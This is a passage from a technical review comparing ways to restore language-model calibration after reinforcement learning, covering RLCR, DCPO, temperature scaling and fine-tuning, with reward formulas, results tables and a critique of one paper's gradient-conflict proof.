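| First | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| First | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| First | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
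| Second | 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| One that is certainly wrong | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Maximizing this reward therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy for calibration.

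Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the first answer would earn −0.24 on average and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. The same problem returns if the Brier term is replaced with the log score, which Bereket and Leskovec used for forecasts, because the first answer would then earn 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works only if the penalty is bounded relative to the reward for a right answer, and the log score is unbounded.

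The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were impossible to answer with certainty. The table also shows average results on six other datasets. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

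| | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task while giving up about one point of accuracy. On other datasets its ECE was 0.21, which is half the starting model's but still large. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and kept accuracy at 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for RLVR. The classifier did equally well there, though it requires training and running a second model.

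Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the RLCR model writes before it states its confidence. When the researchers instructed the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249. A developer who needs short responses can leave the analysis out and keep most of the benefit.

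The stated confidences can also be used to combine samples, and a vote weighted by them was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. But they were not fully consistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. The total often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

RLCR does not calibrate the token distribution. Its reward is highest when the model always gives its best answer, so a perfectly trained model could give the same answer to a question every time and still state the right confidence.

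### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so it can penalise sound reasoning because the stated confidence was badly chosen. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, three with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.2. The first three responses each earn 0.99 and the last earns 0.36. Because 0.36 is below the group's average, training makes all the tokens in the last response less likely, including the reasoning that led to the right answer.

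*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* avoids this with decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). The reasoning tokens receive the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, and the tokens that state the confidence receive their own:

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the answer's own result, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

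The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged results over five tests. They measured its confidence either from token probabilities or from the number the model wrote.

| | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tokens | 49.0 | 0.311 |
| Before training | Stated | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Tokens | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 0.372 |
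| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy and cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 before training to 0.128. GRPO alone cut it only to 0.372, mostly by raising accuracy. DCPO's responses were no longer than GRPO's and almost always followed the required format.

The advantage over RLCR is less clear. RLCR's accuracy is about four points below GRPO's when GRPO doesn't have to state a confidence, but only one point below when it does. RLCR was more accurate than that second version of GRPO on three of the five tests and less accurate on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which are both very small. Damani and colleagues also found almost no loss in accuracy.

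DCPO's use of absolute error can bias the model's stated confidence, because the average absolute error is lowest at the median of the targets, not the mean. If the model in the example can't tell which of its answers are right, it minimizes the error by stating 0.875 every time, although its accuracy is 0.75. Using only the group's accuracy as the target would remove this bias, but in the experiments it raised ECE to 0.209, perhaps because the model then learned less about which individual answers were wrong. A squared error would remove the bias and keep the information about individual answers.

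DCPO also improved calibration on programming, where average ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.175 with no loss of accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ECE on the five mathematics tests was still between 0.20 and 0.37, which is lower than GRPO's 0.35 to 0.73 but too high for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* justifies separate rewards by proving that, for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy opposes the gradient that improves calibration. The proof assumes a fixed accuracy target. If the target can change, the conflict disappears under the loss that DCPO itself uses.

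Let μ be the model's accuracy on a question, φ(y) the confidence attached to response y, and c the average confidence. The calibration loss is a function ℓ(c, μ). The proof uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's distribution. A small natural-gradient step toward higher accuracy raises μ in proportion to Var(R) and raises c in proportion to Cov(R, φ). The covariance is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence. The proof then measures the agreement between the two gradients as

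agreement = −(∂ℓ/∂c) Cov(R, φ)

For an overconfident model, raising c increases the loss, so the agreement is negative. But μ is also an argument of the loss, and the same step changes it. The appendix writes the loss with the accuracy as its second argument, then differentiates only with respect to confidence. The full chain rule gives

agreement = −(∂ℓ/∂c) Cov(R, φ) − (∂ℓ/∂μ) Var(R)

Under absolute loss, an overconfident model has ℓ = c − μ, and the agreement becomes Var(R) − Cov(R, φ). With rewards of 1 and 0,

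Var(R) = μ(1 − μ)

Cov(R, φ) = μ(1 − μ)(φ_right − φ_wrong)

where φ_right and φ_wrong are the average confidences in right and wrong responses. Their difference can't exceed 1, so the agreement is never negative. It is zero only if the model is always right, always wrong, or has a confidence of exactly 1 in every right response and 0 in every wrong one. None of these exceptions leaves a conflict, and in the last the model isn't overconfident.

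For example, suppose accuracy is 0.6 and average confidence is 0.95 for right responses and 0.85 for wrong ones, so c is 0.91. The covariance is 0.024 and the variance is 0.24. With a fixed target, the agreement is −0.024, which looks like a conflict. With a moving target, it is +0.216, because the step raises accuracy ten times as fast as confidence. Squared loss gives the same sign.

The proof also assumes that the confidence attached to each response never changes. Under this assumption, a model can lower its average confidence only by choosing less confident responses, which are more often wrong. But a model that writes its confidence can keep the same answer and write a lower number. The assumption also fails when confidence comes from token probabilities, because training that sharpens the distribution raises φ itself. The corrected calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that RLVR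 improves calibration.

In the GRPO run, average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy rose more, from 27.5% to 42.5%, and token-based ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370. The paper cites a rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 across the five tests as evidence that overconfidence grew. As the paper defines it, that score can't exceed ECE, which was 0.248 after training, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. The fall in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is better evidence that training damaged the model's confidence estimates.

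Separate rewards can still help in practice. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. The example of a right answer with a badly chosen confidence number explains this without requiring a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

A calibration reward can also act on token probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied tasks in which one token gives the final decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" for a prompt. They found that ordinary RLVR has hardly any moderately confident responses to reinforce. When they sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before training, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the responses.

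The last token probably only repeats the answer already reached in the reasoning, as in mathematics. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore adjust the probability of the decision token directly during reinforcement learning. This reduced ECE by up to 9 percentage points while keeping RLVR's accuracy.

They also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on 500 labelled examples per task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen3-8B reached 83.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.148 after GRPO, and 81.3% with an ECE of 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning. Besides being trained with different objectives, the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the fine-tuned ones answered at once. Some of the fine-tuned models' better calibration may therefore come from answering directly, as it did for the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

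### Temperature scaling

The easiest way to restore calibration after training is to divide the model's scores by a temperature chosen on labelled questions. The developer calculates log loss or ECE at several temperatures and keeps the temperature with the lowest result. This can undo uniform sharpening completely. If training has turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 restores the original values. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer doesn't change.

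A developer can restore calibration without changing the text the model generates by generating responses at one temperature and calculating confidence at another. This suits classification and multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one of a few labels and confidence can be calculated from their probabilities.

Temperature scaling works only if the model's probabilities still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which they can do even when confidence is very high. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) sorted Qwen3-4B's answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, but accuracy rose from 65% in the least confident of those nine to almost 100% in the most confident. Small differences in confidence just below 1 still ranked the answers well, and a higher temperature would spread them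 out.

After step-by-step reasoning, how well rescaling works depends on the task. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the RLVR model's average probability for its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. Rescaling might have removed much of that calibration error without retraining, but none of their baselines used it. On mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, so confidence would barely help a user find wrong answers even after rescaling.

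### Fine-tuning on labelled questions

Brief supervised fine-tuning can correct errors that a single temperature can't. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 labelled multiple-choice questions. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning lowers the log loss on the letter of the right answer. The table compares it with temperature scaling and label smoothing, using ECE on new questions from the same datasets and on a separate science test.

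| | Original | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, same datasets | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B, same datasets | 0.142 | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B, same datasets | 0.156 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B, same datasets | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, separate test | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
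| Vicuna-7B, separate test | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B, separate test | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B, separate test | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on the familiar datasets, but temperature scaling was as good or better for two of the four models on the separate test. Temperature scaling also did better on the familiar datasets by a measure that covers the probability of every option, not only the top one. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the familiar datasets and by 2 to 9 on the separate test, while temperature scaling can't raise accuracy. Fine-tuning hardly changed how often other models preferred the responses, so it preserved most of what preference training had achieved.

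Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy any model can reach with an ECE of zero. By that definition, a model above the threshold must have some calibration error, but nobody can measure the threshold in advance. The threshold also applies only to what the network itself can learn. A separate step that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar answers can reduce the ECE of a model above the threshold without changing its answers.

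The researchers built a second version for models above the threshold. This version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the training datasets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.090. On the separate test, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets. When they trained on the calibration penalty alone, the model moved toward random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

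### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Training a model on solutions from another source can restore calibration but damage reasoning. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used the model's own solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer, accuracy rose to 94.6%. The model's own solutions match its way of reasoning, so training on them changes that reasoning less.

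Xie and colleagues used this method for mathematics and trivia, and used the datasets' own labels for four classification tasks. For classification, they measured confidence from the label probabilities. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over seven tests, including results for models trained with GRPO and DPO on the same data.

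| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved all three measures, although accuracy on trivia without supporting documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The rise in AUROC matters because temperature scaling mostly preserves the ranking of answers and so would change AUROC little. However, the comparison doesn't include temperature scaling. The training data also came from the same tasks as the tests, so the results don't show how well the improvements would transfer to new tasks.

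For the "Yes" or "No" question, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of right and wrong answers, each with the correct verdict. Training on right answers alone would not have taught it when to say "No". The proportions matter because log loss trains the model to match the rate of "Yes" in the data. A model that is right 90% of the time but is trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers will tend to be underconfident.

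The repaired confidence made it easier to decide when to retrieve documents. With a suitable confidence threshold, the model retrieved documents for 58% of trivia questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would get from retrieving them for every question. Before the repair, most confidences were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31%.

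### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Confidence it changes | Labels it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Token probabilities | None beyond the fine-tuning data | Can cause underconfidence |
| GEM | Token probabilities | None beyond the fine-tuning data | Can cause underconfidence; no direct evidence on ECE |
| RLCR | Stated number | Right answers for the training questions | A reinforcement learning run and longer responses |
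| DCPO | Stated number | Right answers for the training questions | A reinforcement learning run and a fixed response format |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement learning | Decision-token probability | Right decisions for the training questions | A reinforcement learning run; needs a one-token decision |
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities | A small labelled set | Cannot correct different errors with one temperature |
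| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Probabilities of answer letters | 3,000 questions in the tests | A short training run; tested only on multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | Label or "Yes" and "No" probabilities | 5,000 examples per task in the tests | Sampling, a training run and one extra check per open answer |

For classification or multiple choice, temperature scaling is the natural first step because it takes little compute and is reversible. If ECE is still high on a separate test set, or AUROC is low, the developer can fine-tune on labelled questions.

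For an assistant that reasons before answering, a stated confidence is easier for people to use than a token probability. A developer who is about to run RLVR already has the correct answers that RLCR and DCPO require, so using either method adds little work. RLCR is simpler, while DCPO keeps errors in the confidence reward from affecting the reasoning. If reinforcement learning is already complete, fine-tuning the model to judge its own answers avoids another run.

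None of the stated-confidence methods restores lost variety. A developer who needs varied samples has to preserve the model's output distribution by using GEM before reward training or an anchor during it.

Every method for restoring calibration needs to be tested on questions from its intended use. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on the kind of questions it was trained on and 0.21 on others, so low calibration error on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration on new tasks.
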